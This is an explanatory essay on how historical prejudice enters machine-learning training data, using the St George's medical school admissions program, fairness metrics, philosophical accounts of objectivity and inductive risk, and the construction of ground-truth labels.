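# Correcting historical bias in training data: the methods, their limits and the meaning of objectivity

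## How past prejudice enters a dataset

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. The examples usually come from records that people kept for another purpose: whom a college admitted, what a doctor diagnosed, whom the police arrested. The resulting model predicts the answer for new cases. If the people whose decisions were recorded were prejudiced, their prejudice is one of the patterns in the data, and it often helps the model predict what they would have decided. Computer scientists, statisticians and lawyers have worked for years on detecting and correcting for such patterns. They agree on most of the mathematics but less on what a corrected dataset should look like.

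An early, well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program for the first screening of applications, the stage at which the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how the assessors chose, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the program's results matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the same applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

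The program closely matched the selection panel, but sources differ on whether the often-repeated figure of 90–95% is a correlation or a rate of agreement. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (dated 1998 in the AI Incident Database), gives a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, also describes a correlation. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time. A correlation describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, while an agreement rate counts matching verdicts. Because three-quarters of applicants failed anyway, a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel about 75 percent of the time. Correlation is probably the right reading, since the editorial is the source closest to the events.

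The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could carry a 15-point penalty, and the average penalty for women was three points. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes seeing the effect in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked an administrator to enter the same application first as a Caucasian man's and then as a non-Caucasian woman's. The score rose from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Lower scores were evidently better, so the penalties must have been added to the score, and the 18-point difference equals their sum.

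Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law against race discrimination. The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in admissions. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures (Hansard, *st georges medical school*, 1988). The usual estimate is that up to 60 people a year missed an interview because of their sex or race, out of 2,000 applicants according to the editorial or 2,500 according to IEEE Spectrum. Younge describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year. All of these estimates are upper limits. About 70 percent of interviewees received an offer, so 60 lost interviews could have meant some 40 lost offers.

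This was not apparent from the makeup of the student body. About 12 percent of the students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Younge gives part of the explanation. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37 percent had come in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11 percent of the Caucasian entrants. Many applicants whom the school might ordinarily have interviewed seem to have got in later on their grades.

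Some staff had noticed the rules about names and birthplaces before Collier did. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Franglen was right about the origin of the rules. The editorial in the AI Incident Database likewise describes the program as "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". But Franglen offered this as a reason to keep the penalties, when it only explains where they came from.

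### The case in the field's terms

Franglen fitted the program by hand, but it had the same parts as a modern system. The label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, here the panel's grading of an applicant. The features are the recorded facts that the model uses to predict the label, such as exam grades or place of birth. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The protected attributes at issue at St George's were sex and race.

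A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for another. Surname and birthplace were deliberate proxies for race here, but in most datasets features reveal a person's group without anyone intending it. A surname can even reflect prejudice more closely than the ethnic origin it stands for. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* covers 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990, two years after the Commission's report. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, the researchers found that minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to gain acceptance, and that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. They took this as a sign of direct discrimination, since selectors see the name.

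A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label. If a panel invites 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women who apply, the base rates for invitation are 30 and 20 percent. These rates accurately describe the panel's decisions, but they do not alone establish whether the male and female applicants differed.

### From a person to a model

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divides the route from the world to a model into steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way. We can follow these steps through the example of an imaginary woman who goes to hospital in pain and whose file ends up in the training data for a diagnostic model.

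A patient's health reflects the conditions of her life before a hospital records anything about her. If poor housing or bad working conditions made her ill, even an accurate record will show a sick woman from a poor district, and a model will learn that such women are often sick. The hospital also records some things and leaves out others, and it may keep more careful records for some patients than for others.

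The label in a medical dataset may record only whether a doctor diagnosed a disease, when the model's builders want to know whether the patient has it. Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors misdiagnose or fail to diagnose women more often than men for conditions in which self-reported pain is a symptom. For these conditions, the label is therefore a less accurate measure of illness in women than in men.

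Data on a condition may cover only the patients whom somebody thought serious enough to send for further tests. A doctor who doubted a woman's pain may have sent her home, leaving her out of the dataset. Bias can also enter when developers fit the model, because they often use a single rule for everybody. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so one rule for predicting diabetes complications may suit no group especially well, even if the data include equal numbers from each.

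Prejudice can also reinforce itself through the data. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will find more mistakes in that group, and a model trained on records of those mistakes will recommend watching the group even more closely.

Errors that affect everyone alike do less harm than errors that differ between groups, which do not average out. Suresh and Guttag argue that with enough data a model recovers from purely random noise. This is roughly right for noise in a numerical label, but random noise in a feature makes the feature's effect look weaker than it is, however much data there is.

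### Three faults with different causes

Historical bias is unfairness in the world that a dataset reproduces even when it records that world accurately. Suresh and Guttag's example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so an accurate set of pictures would have been 95 percent male. Although no measurement was wrong, Google decided that the accurate answer was a bad one to give and changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

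Measurement bias is error in features or labels that differs systematically between groups. For example, when doctors underdiagnose a disease in women, women's records wrongly show no disease more often than men's do.

Under-representation, or representation bias, occurs when a dataset has too few examples of some kind of case for a model to learn it well. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan than in those from North America and western Europe. Even a sample that matches the population exactly can have this fault, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the population will supply only 5 percent of the examples.

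Other lists are longer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds omitted variables, noting that leaving out a relevant fact can make an existing disparity worse but cannot in general create one by itself.

The same case can fit more than one definition of bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as historical bias because the data faithfully recorded an unjust world. Suresh and Guttag discuss a very similar model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, but classify it as measurement bias because they treat the ratings as a faulty proxy for real qualification. St George's fits both descriptions, since the gradings accurately recorded what the panel did but, as a measure of who would make a good doctor, were off by 15 points for any applicant whose surname counted against them. The type of bias therefore depends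 partly on what a dataset's users take the label to mean, and an engineer can choose the more flattering interpretation without noticing that there was a choice.

### Counting who gets hurt

Researchers compare groups using a few ratios that are easy to confuse. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation, and someone later establishes which claims needed it. Groups A and B each have 100 people. In group A, 20 claims need investigating, and the model flags 16 of them, plus 8 that don't. In group B, 50 claims need investigating, and the model flags 40 of them, plus 5 that don't.

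| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | should be flagged ÷ everyone | 20/100 = 20% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 24/100 = 24% | 45/100 = 45% |
| True positive rate | rightly flagged ÷ all who should be | 16/20 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who should not be | 8/80 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 8/24 = 33% | 5/45 = 11% |
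| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 8/100 = 8% | 5/100 = 5% |

The same model looks fair or unfair depending on which row of the table is used to judge it. People in group B are investigated almost twice as often as people in group A. An innocent person has the same 10 percent chance of being flagged in either group, but a flag is three times as likely to be a mistake in group A. These differences come from the groups' different base rates. For instance, the false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of innocent people, so it is 8 percent in group A (10 percent of 80 percent) and 5 percent in group B (10 percent of 50 percent).

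Some of the rows are used to define standards of fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) defines statistical parity as equal selection rates across groups, and equalized odds as equal true positive and false positive rates. The invented model meets equalized odds but fails statistical parity. Where base rates differ, no model that makes mistakes can equalize every row at once. Ferrara also warns against reading much into these ratios for small groups. If only ten people in a group are innocent, one extra mistake among them raises the false positive rate by ten percentage points.

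Every row except the selection rate and its denominator also assumes that someone knows who should have been flagged. Researchers call the reference values they treat as correct "ground truth", but these are usually more labels from the same source. If anyone at St George's had drawn up such a table in 1979 with the panel's gradings as ground truth, the program would have scored well, because it made few "errors" by that standard for any group of applicants. Interview rates by race could have pointed to the problem, but the school couldn't calculate them because it had no record of applicants' race. The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form.

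### What more data can repair

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. It was trained on too few pictures of women, so adding more reduces the problem. Her colleague finds that his model rates few women as suitable for a job. He collects many more records of women, but the model's ratings don't change, because the same sort of human assessor rated the women in both the old and new records and marked them down.

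In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of missing groups and wrong labels on seven standard datasets. They deliberately biased the training data, left the test data unchanged, and measured the gap in true positive rates between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. For a model that predicts high incomes from American census records, the gap between men and women started at 8 percentage points. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 21 points. Keeping all the women but relabelling a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners had the same effect, and relabelling all of those high earners raised the gap to 55 points. The contrast was starker for chest X-rays, where the gap rose from 1 point to 6 when the researchers removed all the women, and to 48 when they labelled every ill woman as healthy.

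False labels did more damage when other features acted as proxies for a person's group. The researchers tested how well another model could guess the group from the remaining features. It guessed sex almost perfectly from the X-rays, but guessed race only moderately well from a set of employment records. In the employment records, even the most extreme relabelling widened the gap only from 5 points to 9, a change that could be due to chance. This is probably because a model can apply a harsher rule to a group only if it can tell who belongs to it. When it can't, the false labels lower its predictions for everybody, so the gap can stay small even when the damage is considerable. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell.

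The experiment is decent evidence that bad labels are often a worse problem than missing groups, although its test data came from the original datasets, so any prejudice already in them was treated as correct. Leaving groups out can still do harm, as the ImageNet bridegrooms show, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Bad labels are also harder to find. If the test data carry the same false labels as the training data, a model that has learned the prejudice will still score well. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell distorted data from accurate data about groups that really do differ.

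The legal paper *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a related distinction between statistical bias, which engineers can often deal with by cleaning the data or improving the method, and historical bias, which may call for politically contentious structural remedies. This is a reasonable first division, but St George's doesn't fit neatly on either side. A programmer could have deleted the 15 points in a morning. Deciding what scores the applicants misjudged by the old panel should have received would have required a different idea of a good applicant, which the records did not contain.

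## What "objective" and "normative" can mean for data

Franglen wanted his admissions program to be more consistent than the assessors, and it was. It gave the same score to any two applications with the same details. Many people would call that objective. Others would say the program could not be objective, however consistent it was, because it marked applicants down for having a foreign surname. Both are ordinary senses of the word, and arguments over whether a dataset is objective often go wrong because each side is using a different one.

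In the plainest sense, a claim is objective if it is faithful to the facts, whoever makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a day in Durham, in the north of England, that feels hot to a local and very cold to a Mexican. Both can accept that it was 21°C. Philosophers sometimes call the underlying ideal a "view from nowhere", a description that doesn't depend on the describer's perspective. It is probably unattainable. Even a thermometer relies on an assumption about how the substance inside it expands with heat, and mercury, water and air thermometers give different readings between freezing and boiling point. Early experimenters favoured air thermometers because they agreed best with one another. That agreement made them dependable but couldn't prove that they measured the true temperature.

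Objectivity can also mean the absence of personal judgement, which the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity. They describe how nineteenth-century scientists tried to replace the discretion of whoever made a picture with "the invariable routines of mechanical reproduction". Uniform rules for marking exams or keeping accounts are meant to remove personal judgement in much the same way.

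The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that science is objective because competent observers, looking separately, report the same thing. Heather Douglas warns in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* that a whole group can share an illusion, or values that lead every member to miss the same thing.

Objectivity can also mean freedom from values. On this ideal, scientists should keep moral, political and personal values out of the core of their work, which is gathering evidence and deciding which theories to accept. They may still prefer a theory for its accuracy or simplicity, since most philosophers take these to be signs of truth.

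The philosopher Helen Longino treated objectivity as a property of communities rather than individuals. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that a method is objective to the degree that it "permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change the result. This requires recognised places to publish criticism, some shared standards of argument, a community that responds to criticism, and equally distributed intellectual authority. Sandra Harding's "strong objectivity" also requires researchers to examine their own social position and assumptions as critically as their evidence, and to begin their questions from the lives of people whom earlier research ignored. In her view, these people can be wrong, but they are well placed to notice what a like-minded group takes for granted.

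### Having one kind and lacking another

Douglas distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and groups them by where one would look to check for them. The last column gives examples of how each might apply to data.

| Where to look | Sense | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | The result works reliably as a tool for doing something else | Doctors adjust a drug by a blood measure, and patients improve |
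| Dealings with the world | Convergent | Independent methods give the same result | A scan and a biopsy both find the tumour |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence | A researcher records the result she hoped not to find |
| One person's reasoning | Value-free | No values enter the reasoning at all | None; Douglas would drop this sense |
| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | The reasoner takes a balanced position among reasonable values | A review gives each side of a live dispute its due |
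| A group's procedures | Procedural | Anyone who follows the rule gets the same result | Clerks mark a multiple-choice test with a key |
| A group's procedures | Concordant | People judge separately and agree | Three annotators choose the same label |
| A group's procedures | Interactive | People with different views argue until they agree | Doctors and patients settle a definition of "severe pain" |

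Each of these kinds of objectivity comes in degrees, and none guarantees another. The St George's program was highly objective in the procedural sense, because nobody's mood affected the score. But its rules reflected the panel's preferences, so removing individual judgement did not remove values. The philosopher Arthur Fine, whom Douglas quotes, wrote that "Bias and the impersonal are quite happy companions". The school also did badly on Longino's test, because Franglen reassured staff who questioned the rules but the rules did not change.

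A record can also have convergent objectivity without agreement between observers. For example, a birdwatcher alone in a wood might identify a species by its colouring and then by its song, which are two fairly independent lines of evidence.

Douglas would drop the value-free sense because she thinks people confuse it with detachment. It is bad reasoning to ignore evidence because it is unwelcome, but not to take more care to avoid the kind of mistake one thinks is worse. A rule against all values forbids both. In practice, she argues, such a rule only leads scientists to hide their choices, so that nobody else can examine them.

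One difficulty with interactive objectivity is deciding who gets to take part. Participants need to know enough to contribute, but strict competence requirements tend to select people with the same training and blind spots. For a medical dataset, a panel of specialists might agree quickly on what counts as severe pain, while a panel that included patients might take longer but could well produce better labels.

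### Descriptive and normative data

Descriptive data show how things are or were, while normative data show how they ought to be. The same files can be either, depending on what people claim about them or do with them. For example, a collection of portraits in which half the chief executives are women is wrong as a survey of who holds the job today. If the collection is meant to show who ought to hold the job, it may be good or bad, but counting actual chief executives cannot prove it wrong.

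Many labels both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such terms "thick concepts", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous technology" as an example. Someone who calls a technology dangerous predicts that it could cause harm and judges that risk to be bad. "Suitable candidate", "toxic comment" and "needs investigation" also combine description with evaluation. An annotator can't apply these labels by observation alone, and a neutral substitute usually leaves out what somebody wanted to know.

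Descriptive data can also become normative without anyone changing a record. At St George's, the panel's past gradings became the standard for new applicants once the school let the program reject them. The same happens whenever an organisation trains a model to predict its past decisions and then uses the model to make new ones.

Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) argue in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that every dataset about people follows some world-view, so curating one is a political act. They suggest that instead of trying to fix specific biases one at a time, curators could deliberately choose data that represent the concepts of race, gender and class that an AI system should perpetuate. They also want the people whom a system affects to help design and curate it.

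Collecting data about people always requires deciding what to count, but accuracy still matters once that decision is made. A hospital planning its cardiac ward needs to know how many women have heart disease. If it planned from data showing how many would have it in a fairer world, some of those women would die. Normative data, which describes such a fairer world, makes more sense for systems whose output people treat as examples, such as image search. Even there, a curator who presents normative data as a record of the facts misleads everyone who uses it.

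### A thousand chief executives

Google's decision to show more women in its results for "CEO" left open how many more. In an invented example, women hold 10 percent of a country's chief-executive posts, make up 30 percent of the qualified candidates and are half of all adults. Someone assembling 1,000 photographs labelled "chief executive" would have to decide whether women should appear in 100 of them, to match current posts, 300, to match qualified candidates, or 500, to match the adult population.

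A hundred is the descriptive answer, and it does well on several of Douglas's tests. The collector can check the figure against company registers and, separately, against annual reports. Two assistants following the same instructions would arrive at the same number, and people who disagree about feminism could agree on it. The figure still depends on which companies the definition includes. If the 10 percent covers only large companies, adding every shop and salon with an employee might raise it to 25 percent. Using the count as the target is also a value judgment, even if the count itself can be free of values, because a collector who picks 100 has decided that the pictures should repeat the present state of affairs, whatever produced it.

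Three hundred looks like a compromise between fact and fairness. It is meant to show roughly how many women there would be if boards chose among qualified people without regard to sex. Nobody can check that by photographing actual chief executives, and it depends heavily on the word "qualified", which is a thick concept. The share of women might be 30 percent if ten years in senior management is enough, but 15 percent if candidates must also have run a division, partly because some companies rarely let women run divisions. So a figure meant to correct for past prejudice can contain a good deal of it. People will disagree about the criterion, but once everyone accepts one, the count is as repeatable as the count of actual chief executives.

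Choosing 300 because it lies between the other two would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being in the middle does not make a position better supported by the evidence. Douglas adds that balance is the wrong aim when racist or sexist values are at one end of the range, because there are good moral reasons to give those values no weight.

Including 500 women matches the adult population but overstates women's share of chief executives by 40 percentage points. This rule is also the easiest to follow, so it has a high degree of procedural objectivity. The reasons for it are moral, perhaps that a girl who looks up the job should see it as open to her. Douglas suggests that values can also be objective, in the concordant or interactive sense, if people agree on them, particularly after a diverse group has argued them through. If such a group settled on 500, while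 a lone collector picked 100 without consulting anyone, the collection with 500 would have the better claim to interactive objectivity, even though it describes chief executives less accurately.

A developer can also have a purely technical reason for choosing 500. A model that must recognise chief executives of both sexes needs enough pictures of each, so the developer could want equal numbers without holding any view about who should run companies. An economist measuring progress would want 100. No single proportion suits both uses, which is a reason to record the sex of each person and the source of each photograph, so that users can draw the sample they need. But most image collections come with fixed proportions, and few users change them.

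### The argument from inductive risk

Someone might accept all this and still hope to keep values out of the rest of the work. The collector chooses a target, with whatever values that involves, and after that labelling is just a matter of getting the facts right. The best-known argument against this hope comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) It runs as follows:

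1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one may be wrong.
3. Accepting a hypothesis therefore means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone sensible would demand more evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it would do far more harm. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

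Rudner deliberately left out some more familiar arguments, such as that scientists choose what to study and have human prejudices. Critics could answer that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that prejudice is a failure to do science properly. The fourth premise is harder to dismiss because it applies even to a scientist who does everything right. Statisticians face it openly when they choose a significance level. At the usual 5 percent, a researcher accepts a false alarm in about one in twenty tests where there is nothing to find, and a textbook that Rudner quotes admits that the customary levels have no "rigid theoretical justification". Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists adopt their profession's standards when they join it, so they needn't weigh the consequences each time. That may well be how science works, but then the profession made the value judgement when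 it set the standards.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first premise, arguing that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should say how probable each one is and leave the decisions to other people. For example, a doctor may want to give a batch of polio vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch contains no live virus might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe is bound to serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it gives the vet the wrong answer. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against what they stand to lose.

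Rudner had anticipated this. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, so the same argument applies to that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. Neither reply is entirely satisfying, because stating a degree of confidence isn't obviously the same as accepting a further claim about it, but somebody does have to settle on a number. Jeffrey conceded that his view had difficulties that might be fatal, including that laws appear in physics textbooks without probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

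A stronger answer to Jeffrey is that the values have already come in by the time anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes this case with a study of labels. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists looked at slides of the rats' livers and recorded which had tumours. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the same slides read again in 1980, and in 1990 seven pathologists read them once more at the request of the paper industry. Douglas gives the results, in rats with tumours:

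| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

At the middle dose, the tumour rate exceeded that of the undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. Any probability a scientist reported to a regulator would depend on which set of labels the scientist used. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

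Some slides were borderline, and the seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed often enough that they settled the labels by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will miss some tumours, which makes dioxin look safer and puts the public at risk, while calling them all tumours will raise false alarms and may cost industry money needlessly. Hiding the doses from the pathologists normally helps, because a habit of strictness then affects all the groups alike, but it couldn't fully work here because the livers at the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that an expert would recognise. Most of the borderline slides came from those two groups.

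In the table, the regulator's reading had the most tumours and the industry's the fewest. This suggests that values influenced the labels but doesn't prove it, because pathologists had also revised their categories for rat livers in the 1980s, which could explain some or all of the drop. Douglas's argument doesn't depend on that suspicion, since even honest experts have to classify doubtful slides and can foresee the consequences of a mistake.

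Values also affect how scientists interpret the labels. None of the readings showed a significant rise in tumours at the lowest dose. This could mean that low doses are harmless, or that 50 rats are too few to reveal one extra tumour per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set their dioxin limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost around $3 million.

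Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence is enough but must never count as evidence themselves, so wanting X to be true is not a reason to conclude that it is. The boundary isn't always clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a scientist who dreads one kind of error might pick a statistical method that is likely to avoid it, which can look a lot like choosing the answer in advance. Since nobody has a general theory of which values are harmless, the encyclopedia suggests that the value-free ideal may still be useful as a first approximation.

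### Where to put the cut-off

Much of the labelling in machine learning is like reading those slides. How sure annotators are varies from case to case, but they have to record yes or no, so they apply a cut-off for how sure is sure enough for a "yes", whether or not anyone has chosen it.

Jeffrey explains the underlying reasoning with the example of a frozen lake. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that getting wet is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good. Multiplying the value of each outcome by its relative likelihood gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the skater should try. If falling in were five times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 5 = −1, and the skater should stay on the bank, even though the ice and the evidence are the same.

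The same sum gives a cut-off for labels. Let *p* be the annotator's probability that a benefit claim needs investigating, *F* the harm of wrongly labelling it so, and *M* the harm of missing it. Labelling the claim "needs investigation" does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The cut-off is 20 percent if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation, and 80 percent if the reverse is true. A claim with a probability of 30 percent gets opposite labels under the two policies. Over 100 such claims, the low cut-off flags about 70 blameless people for investigation, and the high one misses about 30 cases. An annotator who has never thought about *F* and *M* still uses a cut-off, which implies some view of how the two harms compare.

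The cut-off can even create a difference between groups. In the invented benefits office of the previous section, 20 of the 100 claims in group A needed investigating and 50 of the 100 in group B. Suppose those figures came from a reviewer with a 20 percent cut-off, who was certain that 10 claims in each group needed investigating and 30 percent sure about the other 10 in group A and the other 40 in group B. With an 80 percent cut-off, the same reviewer would have recorded a base rate of 10 percent in both groups. The best estimate of the true numbers is 13 in group A and 22 in group B, because about three in ten of the doubtful claims needed investigating.

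Jeffrey's advice is useful here, but much less so once the labels have been reduced to yes or no. Before then, annotators could record how sure they are, or a project could keep all seven pathologists' votes instead of the majority verdict, and each user could apply a cut-off to suit the purpose. Afterwards, a model trained on the low-cut-off labels might output a 70 percent probability that a claim "needs investigation", but this would be the probability that a reviewer with a low cut-off would have said so. Raising the model's threshold doesn't recover how sure the reviewer was.

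### Mars, mushrooms and constructed truth

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, the product of decisions about which sources to trust, how to interpret observations, what to record and who checks it. Any of these decisions could have gone differently. They come close to saying that nobody should talk of ground truth at all, and they want researchers to describe a model's reliability as "situated", meaning that it holds in a particular context and may not hold elsewhere.

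Even data from instruments have to be labelled with a purpose in mind. One team trained a model to sort images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74 percent accuracy. The researchers then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, trained a new model and got 92 percent. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because confusing two kinds of terrain no longer counts as a mistake when they share a class. Högberg and colleagues say that neither ground truth is the right one until its purpose is known. To choose a landing site for a rover, planners have to decide which distinctions matter and how accurate the model must be.

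The mushroom dataset is a case of inductive risk. It is a standard dataset for practicing machine learning that lists the physical characteristics of mushrooms and labels each one edible or poisonous, using a field guide. When the guide gave a mushroom's edibility as unknown, the dataset's creator labeled it poisonous. That rule is excellent for someone deciding what to eat, but it may add errors for someone testing whether a program can learn what poisonous mushrooms have in common. Nobody can remove those errors because the dataset doesn't show which mushrooms were doubtful. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, users who need different standards of proof get the same label.

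An obvious objection is that things people construct needn't be arbitrary. The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall only because people agreed on the metre and on how to measure with it, but its height doesn't depend on who measures it. Philosophers and sociologists debated a harder case in the 1980s and 1990s. Harry Collins argued that physicists looking for gravitational waves faced a circular problem, because they could trust a detector only if it gave correct results, and could recognise correct results only with a detector they trusted. In his view, careers and community interests helped to break the circle. Allan Franklin replied that physicists break it with good reasons, such as having calibrated the instrument and ruled out sources of error. But even Collins didn't think the influence of careers and community interests necessarily made the results arbitrary.

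Of the four objections that Högberg and colleagues answer, the closest to this one is the view that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that different choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but it shows only that there were alternatives, some of which may be worse than others. They answer the suggestion that experts work like oracles or neutral sensors by pointing out that medical experts disagree with one another and even with their own earlier readings. This is a good reason not to trust a single expert's label, but it doesn't show that the presence of a tumour depends on experts' agreement. They also deny that more data could remove the element of choice, which seems right. They answer the complaint that documenting every choice is too much work by saying that the work is necessary.

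Högberg and colleagues' examples support a more modest conclusion than their title's claim that a ground truth is "not an Objective Truth". In a catalogue of Martian craters, "fresh" meant that there were images from both before and after the impact. They remark that some genuinely fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because an image was missing. But a crater can be genuinely fresh only if its age doesn't depend on the label. The mushrooms of unknown edibility were likewise either safe to eat or not, whatever the field guide recorded. And if the five Martian classes were made by merging the original 14, the two ground truths can't contradict each other, because each detailed label implies one broad label. At one point they call the process arbitrary only "to some degree".

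That degree depends on the label. Nobody chooses the age of a crater, but terrain has a correct type only once somebody has fixed the list of types. Whether a sentence is insulting may depend on who reads it, and Högberg and colleagues' argument is much stronger for labels of this kind. When annotators disagree about such a sentence, some may be careless, but others may understand it differently, and a majority vote removes that difference from the data. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, under a procedure that assumed they would all understand the categories in the same way. The label St George's needed, "good applicant", is probably more like "insulting" than like a crater's age.

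One of their recommendations is to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, which would help to show how much the choices matter in a particular case. The three readings of the rat livers used the same slides from the same animals, so they already amount to an imperfect test of this kind. Each reading found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the undosed rats, but the readings differed by a factor of three on how many rats had tumours at the middle dose.

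## Standardisation: the same categories and the same rule for everyone

The readings of the rat livers may have differed partly because pathologists changed their categories between the first reading and the last. Standardisation, the usual way to prevent this, means fixing categories, units, coding rules and procedures in advance so that records made by different people are comparable. A group of clinics might agree to record weight in kilograms, to count anyone who has smoked in the past month as a smoker, and to take blood pressure only after the patient has sat still for five minutes. Without the smoking rule, a clinic could appear to have more smokers than its neighbour just because it counted people who had given up.

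Standardisation provides what Douglas calls procedural objectivity. It removes inconsistency between recorders and much of their individual discretion, but not a bias that all the recorders share or one built into the rule.

Suppose two assessors score applicants for a course, and every applicant deserves 60. One assessor adds five points to every score, and the other takes five off. Both also take four points off anyone with a foreign surname. The college then replaces their judgement with a scoring guide that reproduces the average of their past scores.

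| Who scores | Local surname | Foreign surname |
|---|---|---|
| Generous assessor | 65 | 61 |
| Strict assessor | 55 | 51 |
| Anyone using the guide | 60 | 56 |

Before the guide, an applicant's score could vary by 10 points depending on who read the form. The guide removes this variation but keeps the four-point penalty for foreign surnames, because both assessors applied it. If the pass mark is 58, the guide also makes the results more unequal. Previously, the generous assessor passed everybody and the strict one failed everybody, so both groups had an even chance of passing. With the guide, everyone with a local surname passes and everyone with a foreign surname fails. Inconsistency between assessors can therefore reduce the effect of a bias they share, although real applicants vary, so a penalty of this size would mainly affect people near the pass mark.

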